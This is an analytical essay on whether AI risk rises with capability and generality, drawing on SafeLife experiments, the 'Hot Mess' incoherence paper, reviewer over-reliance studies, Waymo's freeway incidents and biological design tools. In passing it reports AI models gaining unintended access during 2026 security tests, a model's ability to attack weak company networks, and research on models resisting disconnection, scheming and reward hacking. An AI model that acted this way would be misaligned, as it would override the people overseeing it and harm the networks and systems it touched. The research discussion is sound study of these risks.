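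The skills that help attackers can also help defenders. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, partly so that they could use it to secure their software, and judged that the benefits for defence justified the risks. In Anthropic's tests on the Firefox browser, the model could turn four different bugs into working attacks, while Opus 4.6 could use only one of them, and unreliably. Almost every successful attack relied on the same two bugs, which Firefox's developers had already fixed.

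Whether defenders gain an advantage over attackers depends on how quickly they can act. If attackers can download a comparable model four to eight months later, as the gap in 2025 suggested, defenders have until then to find flaws and install repairs. A browser can update itself overnight, but a hospital may run old equipment for years. The delay is usually worse in biology because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than fixing a bug.

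### Whether capability gives a system power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that people debating dangerous AI confuse capability with power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. A system can be extremely capable without having much power. They expect people to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and to trust a system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less critical work. A system that followed instructions so literally that it caused disasters would fail long before people trusted it with such decisions. They therefore want safety policy to focus on limiting AI systems' power.

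This matches the invented example, where people's decisions about workload and permissions increase harm 50-fold. A developer could prevent most of the increase by making those decisions differently, without making the model less capable.

The Mythos Preview case is harder to reconcile with their account of how systems earn trust. Early versions proved reliable, so Anthropic's staff gave them more freedom, but the serious failures were too rare to show up in the initial tests. Early success in minor jobs can show that a system doesn't fail often, but it is weak evidence that the system doesn't fail in one task out of 100,000.

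Capable models have also obtained access that nobody meant to give them, as in the 2026 break-ins during security tests. But the early versions of Mythos Preview never showed that they could access their own weights, the numbers that make up a model. They would have needed that access to operate independently of Anthropic. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power is sound, but people control a model's power less completely than their essay suggests.

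### From test scores to actual harm

Another objection is that high test scores may not lead to harm in practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) provides the best evidence for this. In its laboratory trial, 153 novices worked on tasks that modelled the steps for producing a virus from genetic material.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The models had scored very well on written biology tests, but the people using them had no detectable advantage in the lab, where novices also need dexterity, practice and judgement.

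The trial is better evidence against a large effect than against a moderate one. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed even a doubling of the success rate. People with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks, though the differences could be due to chance.

Hacking tests are closer to real attacks, because a model can carry out an attack itself without any laboratory work. According to Anthropic, the simulated networks in outside tests of Mythos Preview had weaknesses that are common in real networks, such as outdated software and reused login credentials. To succeed, the model had to link a series of attacks across different machines.

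But the simulations had no active defences and lacked much of the protective software that real companies use. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview could independently carry out a complete attack on at least a small company network with weak security. An alert security team might have stopped it, but not every company has one.

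## Whether risk rises steadily with capability

Greater capability can reduce risk, because better systems make fewer mistakes, but it can also increase risk, because some kinds of harm take skill. As capability grows, risk might therefore fall steadily, rise steadily, or rise and then fall. In the last case, moderately capable systems are the most dangerous, because they work well enough for people to trust them more than they should. Anyone replacing a system with a better one needs to know which effect is larger for that particular upgrade.

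If risk always falls as capability grows, making systems more capable is itself a safety measure. If risk always rises, each improvement needs a new safeguard. If risk peaks somewhere in the middle, a partial improvement can leave a system riskier than no improvement would.

### An early test in SafeLife

*Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2021) compares capability with side effects in SafeLife, a set of simple game levels built on Conway's Game of Life. Each level is a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three live neighbours, and a live cell dies unless it has two or three. The agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy live cells next to it.

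The agent must grow live cells on marked squares and then walk to an exit, which opens once enough of the squares are full. It passes if it reaches the exit within 1,000 steps. Levels can also contain green cells that are alive at the start. The researchers want the agent to leave these alone, but the reward doesn't depend on them. Green cells sometimes block the way, so the agent can gain by destroying them.

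The side-effect score compares the grid with what it would have become if the agent had never existed:

1. After the agent finishes, let its grid run for another 1,000 steps and record where the green cells are.
2. Run an untouched copy of the starting grid to the same point in time.
3. Measure how much work it would take to rearrange the green cells in one record to match the other.
4. Divide by the number of green cells in the untouched copy.

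An agent that disturbs nothing scores 0, and one that destroys every green cell scores 1. In one example, an agent places a live cell beside a green structure, which collapses a few steps later. The level has seven green cells, and the agent scores 4/7, or 0.57. Running the grid forward reveals damage that appears only after the agent has gone. It also means an agent that makes green cells multiply can score above 1.

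Burden and colleagues trained agents with two common methods, deep Q-networks (DQN) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for 5, 10 or 30 million steps. They also included an agent that acts at random. Each agent played 1,000 episodes, or attempts at a level, at each of 13 difficulty settings. The final column below is the side-effect score divided by the pass rate.

| Agent | Levels passed | Average side-effect score | Side effects per level passed |
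|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.7% | 0.688 | 7.1 |
| DQN, 5 million steps | 4.3% | 0.229 | 5.3 |
| DQN, 10 million | 9.8% | 0.268 | 2.7 |
| DQN, 30 million | 29.9% | 0.247 | 0.83 |
| PPO, 5 million | 68.2% | 0.324 | 0.48 |
| PPO, 10 million | 67.8% | 0.241 | 0.36 |
| PPO, 30 million | 70.9% | 0.243 | 0.34 |

Among the trained agents, damage per attempt shows no clear relationship with capability. The weakest agent passed 4% of levels and the strongest 71%, yet they did almost the same damage. The most destructive passed 68%. Damage also varied greatly between episodes, with a standard deviation of about 0.34 for both the weakest and the strongest agents, well above their average damage.

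The random agent did about three times as much damage as the weakest trained agent, although it passed more levels. It probably did more damage because it moved around more, with an exploration rate of 35% compared with 7%. An incompetent agent that hardly does anything is fairly safe, as is an incompetent system that nobody relies on.

Risk per completed job falls steeply as the agent becomes more skilled, because it needs fewer attempts. To complete 100 levels, the weakest trained agent would need about 2,300 attempts and the strongest about 140. The better agent is therefore much safer if the job has to get done, although skill makes little difference to the risk over a fixed number of attempts.

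#### The peak within one agent's results

Burden and colleagues did find a peak in side effects when they sorted each PPO agent's episodes by reward, measured as a share of the maximum for that level. Side effects rose as reward went from 0 to about 0.4, then declined more slowly as it approached 1. The researchers suggest that the agent only partly knew what to do in the middling episodes. It may have been stuck in a loop and touched almost nothing when it earned very little reward, and it did the task directly and finished quickly when it earned full reward.

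This supports a claim about half-understood tasks, not half-competent systems. A good driver may have most of their accidents on roads they half know, but that doesn't make half-trained drivers more dangerous than untrained ones. Middling agents would be the worst overall only if they had the most middling episodes and did as much damage in those episodes as other agents do. The table shows little sign of this. The 30-million-step DQN agent had the most middling average reward (0.495), but its side-effect score was about the same as the strongest agent's.

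The levels may also explain part of the peak. Longer episodes did more damage, and some grids make it harder to avoid green cells regardless of the agent's skill. Burden and colleagues suggest treating the difficulty of earning the reward and the difficulty of avoiding damage as separate quantities.

Burden, Hernandez-Orallo and Heigeartaigh (2022) tried to remove the danger at intermediate levels of capability in a follow-up paper, *How Sure to Be Safe?* They confirmed that task difficulty affects the size of side effects in SafeLife and a second environment, Vase World. They then added a measure of the agent's confidence and a cautious policy that takes over whenever confidence drops below a threshold. This achieved combinations of performance and safety that the agents couldn't reach alone. The method depends on an agent's confidence falling when its competence does, so it offers little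 protection from an agent that is confident but wrong.

### Random failures and consistent ones

SafeLife's agents are tiny by current standards. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines a related question, whether language models' remaining failures look more like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or more like random error as the models improve.

They split a model's error into two parts:

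Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that answers 110 every time has a bias of 10 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 100. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has no bias but a variance of 100, so its mean squared error is also 100. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

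The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of models in several sizes. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety-related behaviour, such as whether a model would resist being disconnected. Each model usually attempted each question at least 30 times, so the researchers could estimate how much its answers varied.

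Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question and found that the longer half were more incoherent, although about equally accurate. But giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in most of them.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than smaller ones at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, their errors were as random as those of smaller models or somewhat more so, though the paper describes this trend as noisy.

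They infer from this that future failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about systems that consistently pursue a badly chosen goal from training, so they recommend more research on reward hacking.

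#### A share is not an amount

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance (random error) rather than bias (consistent error), so it doesn't measure how much error there is in total. For example, a model might have a total error of 1.0, with 0.6 from bias and 0.4 from variance, while its successor has a total of 0.2, with 0.05 from bias and 0.15 from variance. Incoherence would rise from 40% to 75%, even though variance fell by more than half and bias by more than 90%. So the study can't by itself show whether risk rises or falls with capability.

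The same arithmetic limits how reassuring the result is. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM points out that a model with tiny variance and even tinier bias would count as very incoherent, which is no reason to expect that it won't pursue a harmful goal. A rock would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also objects that coherence stayed level or improved with model size in most of the experiments, and that bias can come from a lack of skill, so a small model that always gives the same wrong answer needn't have a wrong goal.

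These are good objections, and Hägele and colleagues accepted some of them. A reply on their behalf said that they had measured only whether errors are consistent across repeated attempts, and that they would revise some of the writing, which overstated the implications for superintelligence. They now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent".

The finding about longer reasoning has held up better, but its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the available answers than a short one. If so, the pattern may come from the questions rather than the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* separates models that lose track of a warning over a long task from models that never look for the danger and models with faulty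 values. Its author proposes repeating the warning just before the risky decision to see whether the model still goes wrong. The author expects most failures would disappear, and considers blundering agents a more pressing danger than scheming ones.

All the language models in the study date from 2025, and the newest were at the frontier that summer. The study also required tasks with a known correct result, so it provides little evidence about a model that hides its aims.

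#### Longer jobs can cancel the gain

Repeating a task exposes random errors, and averaging the results reduces them. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Averaging can't correct irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, so random errors in those actions accumulate.

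A more reliable model can fail just as often as a weaker one if people give it longer jobs. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a 100-step job 37% of the time. A better model that gets 99.9% of steps right completes the same job 90% of the time. But if people then give it 1,000-step jobs, its success rate drops back to 37%, and each failure may waste or damage more.

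Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, had earlier proposed that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently, according to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. On this account, a system can become more dangerous even as it becomes less coherent. If total capability doubles while the coherent fraction falls from 60% to 40%, effective capability rises by a third.

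### When people stop checking

The best argument that risk peaks at intermediate capability is that people check a system that is often wrong but stop checking one that is usually right. A system in between may make plenty of mistakes that nobody is looking for.

But less checking doesn't guarantee a peak. If an AI's error rate halves, the number of errors that reach the world rises only if the share that gets past reviewers more than doubles. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out when a sensible reviewer should stop checking. Suppose that it takes an average of κ minutes to find a defect, R minutes to repair it, and c minutes to deal with the consequences if it gets through. Checking pays as long as the AI's error rate is above

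q† = κ / (c − R)

With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, this threshold is 0.85%. When the AI's error rate is above it, a reviewer who knows the true rate checks less as the AI improves, by just enough to keep the rate of missed defects at 0.85%. Below it, the reviewer stops checking, and missed defects fall along with the AI's errors. The curve is therefore flat at first and then falls, with no peak.

Other reviewers produce different curves. The table also includes one who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is, and one who checks either everything or nothing. We assume that the second reviewer's full check takes 30 minutes and catches every defect, so it is worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above about 5.1%.

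| AI's error rate | Missed by a well-informed reviewer | Missed by a reviewer who trusts too much | Missed by an all-or-nothing reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.85% | 8.5% | 0% |
| 5% | 0.85% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.85% | 0.85% | 0.85% | 0.85% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Trusting the AI too much makes the results worse, but it doesn't create a peak in risk if the excess is the same at every level. The all-or-nothing reviewer does create a peak, just below the point where checking stops. A peak would also appear if trust grew faster than reliability, for instance if a reviewer judged a poor AI correctly but overrated a decent one.

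The all-or-nothing reviewer doesn't have to be irrational either. At an error rate of 5%, skipping the check saves 30 minutes, and missed defects take up 30 minutes on average. A reviewer who also deals with the defects is therefore no worse off for skipping it. In Lijo's model, a better AI can't leave a well-informed reviewer worse off if all the time lost is their own, because they could always go on checking as before. But when somebody else deals with the defects, skipping the check saves the reviewer time and takes up that person's.

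Lijo tested some of this with an AI model that reviewed short business briefs written by another model. When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked more figures as the rate rose, but it tended to check everything or nothing. When told that the writer erred a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and missed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none before. The experiment gives no direct evidence about people, but it matters in its own right because developers now use AI to review AI, as Anthropic did with its transcripts.

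#### Evidence from automation

Researchers studied human reliance on machines long before language models. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation in fields such as aviation and process control. A higher degree means the machine does more of the job, from gathering information to choosing and carrying out an action.

More automation was associated with better performance when everything worked (a rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1) and with worse performance when the machine broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). The correlations were stronger, at 0.68 and −0.90, in experiments where the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do, but these figures come from six experiments at most.

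This is good evidence for a trade-off but can't establish a peak. Rank correlations show an effect's direction but not its size, so they can't show whether losses during breakdowns outweigh gains the rest of the time. If breakdowns become a tenth as common and each does five times as much damage, total harm still halves. Degree of automation also differs from capability, since people can hand a whole job to a poor machine. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt more broadly whether experiments of this kind can predict performance in complex workplaces at all.

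#### Evidence from people checking AI

Newer experiments leave little doubt that wrong AI answers mislead people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Even very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

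Shaw and Nave found in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* that faulty AI also lowered people's accuracy on general reasoning tasks, regardless of time pressure or incentives. *“Cognitive surrender” leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* reports that 1,372 participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. Training doesn't remove the problem. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given suggestions with planted errors did significantly worse on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free ones.

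An experiment can find a peak, though, only if it varies how good the AI is. Dell’Acqua did this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters, who judged job applications alone or with an AI that was right either 75% or 85% of the time. Collins (2024) calculated in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters were 72.3% accurate alone, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the stronger one. The stronger AI made two-fifths fewer errors than the weaker one, but the recruiters who used it were no more accurate.

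This looks more like a flat curve than a peak. Collins doubts that the small difference between the two AI groups would replicate, partly because the recruiters read differently worded descriptions of each AI. He is more confident that people put in less time and effort with the better AI. He also notes that the stronger AI would have scored 85% on its own, so in this case the recruiters should perhaps have trusted it more.

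People can trust AI too little. In a question-answering contest described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct AI advice, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. Where distrust is the bigger problem, a more persuasive AI could reduce errors.

How the AI presents its work matters too. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested ways of helping people check factual claims. Showing only the evidence the AI had found raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Formats that caused over-reliance raised accuracy more when the AI was right, but lowered it enough when the AI was wrong to cancel the gain. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity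 Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar imbalance when people saw a model's top two answers to questions on which its confidence was low. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, with no significant gain when it was wrong. So even if a peak exists for one design, a different design might lower or remove it.

Two other factors make careful checking harder as AI improves. First, Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that employers have to pay people more to stay vigilant when errors are rare, because almost all of the effort goes into confirming correct work (Knowledge at Wharton, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*). Second, better AI can increase the amount of work that needs checking. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a review agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI. Better screening halves the agency's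 error rate, but it still approves 50% more harmful applications than before.

### A different curve for each kind of harm

Whether risk rises steadily with capability depends on the kind of harm and on what people do when the system improves, so no single curve fits all of this evidence.

| Kind of harm | Likely curve as capability rises | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in a fixed job with fixed checking | Falls | Better systems make fewer mistakes, though not on every kind of task |
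| Mistakes that get past a human reviewer | Flat or peaked, then falling | Good evidence of over-reliance, but only models and indirect evidence for a peak |
| Side effects of an unsupervised agent | No clear trend per attempt, falling per completed job | Six small trained agents in one artificial world |
| Failures in long tasks | Falls for a fixed length, but can level off or rise as people set longer tasks | Arithmetic, with some support from 2025 models |
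| Hacking, sabotage and other harm that takes skill | Rises unless safeguards keep up | Tests of capability and a few real break-ins |

As AI becomes more capable, total risk can fall and then rise, because losses from ordinary mistakes shrink while losses from skilled misbehaviour grow. The argument about trust implies the opposite pattern, in which risk rises to a peak and then falls. For example, a company's AI might cause $10 million a year in losses from ordinary mistakes and $100,000 in expected losses from skilled misbehaviour. A better model reduces losses from mistakes to $4 million and raises those from misbehaviour to $1 million, so the total falls from $10.1 million to $5 million. The next model reduces losses from mistakes to $1 million but raises those from misbehaviour to $8 million, so the total rises to $9 million.

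The company might not notice when risk stops falling and starts to rise. If skilled misbehaviour is rare and very costly, like System B's failure, the company's records would show only the cost of mistakes falling from $10 million to $4 million to $1 million.

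## When narrow systems are dangerous, and when general ones are

When a company replaces an AI system with a more capable one, the new system usually differs in other ways too. It may handle more kinds of work, or it may stop making odd mistakes on tasks that look easy. These two changes can move risk in opposite directions, although people describe both as making a system "more general".

### Breadth and gaps

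Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020) first describe generality as breadth, the number and types of domains a system can handle. Breadth is hard to measure without a clear definition of a domain, so for the rest of the paper they use a different sense, in which a general system has no unexpected gaps below some level of difficulty. They measure this by the steepness of the agent characteristic curve.

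A system can be broad and still have many gaps in its abilities, or be narrow and have few. A good chess program has few gaps at chess but can do nothing else. The chatbots of 2023 covered a wide range of subjects, but they failed at some easy tasks in almost every one.

Making a program more general can increase or reduce the number of errors it makes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital program checks 1,000 prescriptions a day and gets 1% of them wrong, including some simple ones. Two different upgrades could each make it more general. The first gives it four more jobs of the same size, with the same error rate, so it makes 50 errors a day instead of 10. The second adds no new jobs but removes most of the mistakes on simple prescriptions, which lowers the error rate to 0.1%, or one error a day.

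The broader program may still be worth having. If staff used to do the other four jobs with a 2% error rate, errors across all five jobs fall from 90 a day to 50. But the hospital now relies on one program for all five, so a single fault could disrupt them all at once.

### Waymo's cars on freeways

Gaps are most dangerous when a system reaches one and keeps operating normally. Waymo's driverless taxis, which give more than half a million rides a week, did this several times in 2026, despite a very good safety record. According to company figures reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), they were in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers across more than 270 million miles up to June. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's continual changes to its cars and software make it hard to draw firm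 conclusions from past miles.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed much less often than human drivers. The cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Waymo's cars crashed 76% less often than people did in Phoenix and 71% less often in Los Angeles, but only 35% less often in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). San Francisco's streets may be harder for the cars, or its human drivers may crash less often than those elsewhere.

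Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. In April 2026 its cars drove into freeway construction zones around Phoenix six times, five of them on one day, according to The Washington Times (2026). On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure. Waymo paused its freeway rides, recalled 3,871 cars and began gradually restoring the rides in late July.

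On 5 November three more Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes how another Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280 the next day, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a department spokesperson cited "recurring incursions" into zones with construction workers and equipment. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every city, but it called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said that nobody had been hurt.

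The safety record and the ban are compatible. A car that drives into a closure and hits nobody doesn't raise the crash rate. Waymo also compares its cars with human benchmarks for surface streets, and that comparison is weak evidence about safety on freeways.

Even a crash rate that covered every road could hide the gap. Suppose that a car has 1.28 crashes per million miles on ordinary roads but 20 in construction zones, and that these zones make up 1% of its miles. Its overall rate is about 1.47, still 64% below the human figure of 4.06, although in construction zones it crashes about five times as often as the average human driver does overall. (The 20 and the 1% are invented.)

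*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, says the cars could enter these zones at speed because they might fail to recognise the zone or put too much weight on avoiding some other hazard. A car that fails to recognise the zone lacks a skill, but one that gives another hazard too much weight may be able to recognise the zone and avoid the hazard, yet combine these skills badly, which tests of each skill alone would miss.

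A flaw in shared software also affects every car that runs it. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, the mistake is limited to that driver, but seven Waymo cars entered a closure on the same day.

Waymo's narrowness did make the danger easier to contain. The DMV could ban freeway trips and leave the city service running because the known flaw was specific to freeways. But regulators can only restrict a system this way after someone has found the flaw, and Waymo's first repair didn't fix this one.

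### Narrow tools that work as intended

Waymo's cars caused concern where they failed, but a narrow system can also be dangerous when it works. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues warned that people could misuse drug-discovery software to design biochemical weapons. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes how their thought experiment about deliberately optimising for harm became a computational proof. Such software can be dangerous without being general, malfunctioning or having its own aims, if its user intends harm.

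In reply, *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) dismisses the "unreasonable spectre" of AI inventing chemical warfare agents, "as if we didn't already have enough of them". This is a fairly good argument that the software adds little marginal risk, since people who want a chemical weapon can already choose from known ones, and turning a design on a computer into a weapon takes much more work. But it doesn't refute the claim that a useful narrow tool can serve a harmful purpose without being faulty.

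Biology has many more such tools. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) describes them as AI models trained on large amounts of biological sequence data to understand and predict biological processes. One example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures and interactions of biological molecules. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

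Assessors examined 57 of the most advanced biological tools in detail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), apparently drawing on the same assessment, reports that 23% of the best-performing tools had high misuse potential and that 61.5% of those were fully open source, so anyone could download them. Out of 57 tools, that would be about 13 with high misuse potential, eight of them fully open. A separate survey of 375 biological tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

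These figures measure the potential for misuse, not actual misuse. The assessors' rating also depends partly on how easy a tool is to get, so it isn't surprising that many of the highest-rated tools are open. And a tool made for specialists may be of little use to anyone else, which limits how many people could do harm with it.

Narrowness can make safeguards harder to build. A chatbot's user often explains what they want and why, so the developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests. A specialised design tool may receive only a technical specification, which could look the same whether the user is developing a treatment or a weapon. The developer can instead control who has access, as Google DeepMind does by limiting its protein-design tool AlphaProteo to selected researchers, but not once people have downloaded the tool.

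### What breadth adds to risk

Burden and Hernández-Orallo expect risk to rise with generality, partly because a system that is good at many kinds of task takes longer to check. CSER compares a translation program with a household assistant. A tester needs about 300 random trials without a failure to be 95% confident that a system fails at fewer than 1% of the tasks in one domain. If results in one domain can't be used to predict results in another, the translation program needs about 300 trials and an assistant with 100 kinds of chore needs about 30,000.

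The chores can also interact. An assistant that reads email and makes payments could pay a fraudulent invoice, which it couldn't do with either skill alone. A hundred chores make 4,950 pairs, and testing each pair as thoroughly as a single chore would take almost 1.5 million more trials. In practice, a tester would concentrate on the pairs that look dangerous and accept some uncertainty about the rest.

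Breadth also gives people more ways to misuse a system. People can't use Waymo's driving software to write scam emails, but a general model might help them with fraud, hacking and dangerous biology, and its developer needs a safeguard for each. If a model needs 20 safeguards and each independently has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all 20 hold is 36%.

People use broad systems in ways the developers never planned or tested. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of arithmetic. Early language models failed at sums like 20 + 183, so nobody used them for addition. Later models could add numbers with 50 digits or more, and people might reasonably have started using them as calculators, but the same models could fail at 3913 + 92.

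### More predictable, at a price

Burden and Hernández-Orallo counter that a more general system has fewer gaps like the failure at 3913 + 92. Once people know how difficult a task is, they can better predict whether such a system will succeed. It is reassuring, for instance, to know that an assistant will do all the easy tasks well.

This kind of generality would also reduce the amount of testing needed. If we had good reason to think that a system succeeds at everything below a certain difficulty, its results on a sample of easy tasks from a few domains would be evidence about the other domains. The assistant with 100 chores might then need far fewer than 30,000 trials.

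But if capability stays the same, a more general system does worse on the hardest tasks. Agents A and B, from the example with five bands of difficulty, both have a capability of 0.6. A succeeds at everything in the three easier bands and nothing in the two hardest, while B succeeds 60% of the time in every band. With 100 tasks in each band, the results are:

| | Agent A (more general) | Agent B (less general) |
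|---|---|---|
| Failures on the 300 easier tasks | 0 | 120 |
| Failures on the 200 hardest tasks | 200 | 80 |

Burden and Hernández-Orallo warn that hard tasks may be more dangerous than easy ones, especially if people don't understand them. A is therefore the riskier agent if harm comes from failure and people rely on it for the hardest tasks, such as handling an unusual emergency at a power station. But A is safer if the harm comes from an agent succeeding. If the 200 hardest tasks were requests for help with serious attacks, A would help with none and B with 120.

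The trade-off between reliability on easy tasks and performance on hard ones disappears if capability rises too, since a new model can improve at both. A developer with a limited budget may still have to choose between them. Burden and Hernández-Orallo suggest that specialising in some problems may leave a system with less computing power for others.

### Failures at easy tasks

To test whether broad systems become predictable, Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 32 language models from 2020 to 2023 in OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BigScience's BLOOM families. Some were "raw", while developers had trained others to follow instructions or give safer answers.

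The researchers used five kinds of task: adding numbers, unscrambling words, answering questions about cities, answering science questions, and transforming information, such as putting a patient's medicines in alphabetical order. They rated the difficulty of every task from 0 to 100, based on the percentage of people they expected to fail it. They worded each task in 15 natural ways and sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, where avoidant means the model didn't really answer.

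Tasks that people found harder were generally harder for models too. Larger models with more of this extra training gave more correct answers overall. But models made errors at almost every level of difficulty. The main exception was GPT-4, which was almost perfect on easier science questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly at medium and high difficulty, with no clear improvement on easy tasks. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct at the lowest difficulty, after scores on the science questions were adjusted for guessing.

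The models had therefore become more capable but still failed at some easy problems. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers were trying to raise total scores, which a model can do just by solving more hard problems.

The newer models were also less likely to avoid a question and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer. In a separate study, people often accepted wrong answers, even on tasks they recognized as difficult. They checked answers well enough to be safe only on easy additions and a wider range of word puzzles, where checking is simple.

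These results count against the idea that broader systems are more predictable. They are weaker evidence against Burden and Hernández-Orallo's claim, which is about systems without gaps, because these models had many. The models are also now at least three years old, and the study left out models that use tools or elaborate reasoning, both of which could help with a sum like 3913 + 92.

#### Newer models

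More recent evidence is thinner, but it suggests that the gaps have shrunk for exam-style questions. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found almost perfect accuracy on structured multiple-choice questions, both published and newly written, in two languages. Errors were concentrated in questions that required probabilistic reasoning or involved changing scientific knowledge. These results look more like agent A's curve than the 2024 results did.

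Models from different families also gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions. A hospital that used one model to check another might therefore miss the errors it most needed to catch.

Other failures have little to do with a question's difficulty. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve models three times each as tools for automating medical assessment. Most were highly accurate when they completed the task, but several that did excellent work on one run failed outright on another. A model that makes no errors on two runs and fails to finish the third has 100% accuracy on completed work but a 67% success rate, and someone who ran it only once would have a two-in-three chance of seeing a perfect result.

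The same unevenness appears in harder work. Claude Mythos 5, for example, combined exceptional software skills with misread instructions, and o1's results were harder to predict on new tests than on familiar tasks. Together, the 2025 and 2026 results support a narrower version of the 2020 counterpoint. People can now predict success quite well on clear, self-contained questions, but less well when a model has to complete a whole job or faces an unfamiliar kind of test.

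### Building narrow systems for safety

If breadth adds so many ways to go wrong, developers could deliberately build narrow systems. With this possibility in mind, researchers on CSER's project asked about safe trade-offs between generality and capability, and whether thinking about AI progress as a growth in breadth could reveal safer routes to powerful systems. Some proposals are more selective, such as Anthony Aguirre's, which targets systems that combine generality with high intelligence and autonomy.

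A narrow system has fewer domains to test and fewer forms of misuse to block, and it may lack the skills a misaligned system would need to cause trouble outside its domain. A program that only reads X-rays can miss a tumour, but it can't find a weakness in the hospital's network and write code to exploit it. This protection doesn't depend on the program's aims, which are much harder to measure than its skills.

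#### Usefulness

People want general systems because they can adapt. CSER expects some scientific and intellectual progress to require planning, abstract reasoning and real understanding of the world. A collection of narrow programs may be a poor substitute for a general system if the work keeps changing or each problem crosses several fields.

Even a narrow job can require broad understanding. Drivers, for example, have to respond when a police officer slows the traffic or a construction crew moves the cones. Remote staff provide some of the flexibility that Waymo's cars lack by helping when a car runs into problems, which is why Reimer prefers to call the service "highly automated". A narrow system with human support can be a good compromise, but it depends on the system detecting that it needs help, and Waymo's cars sometimes drove straight into closures.

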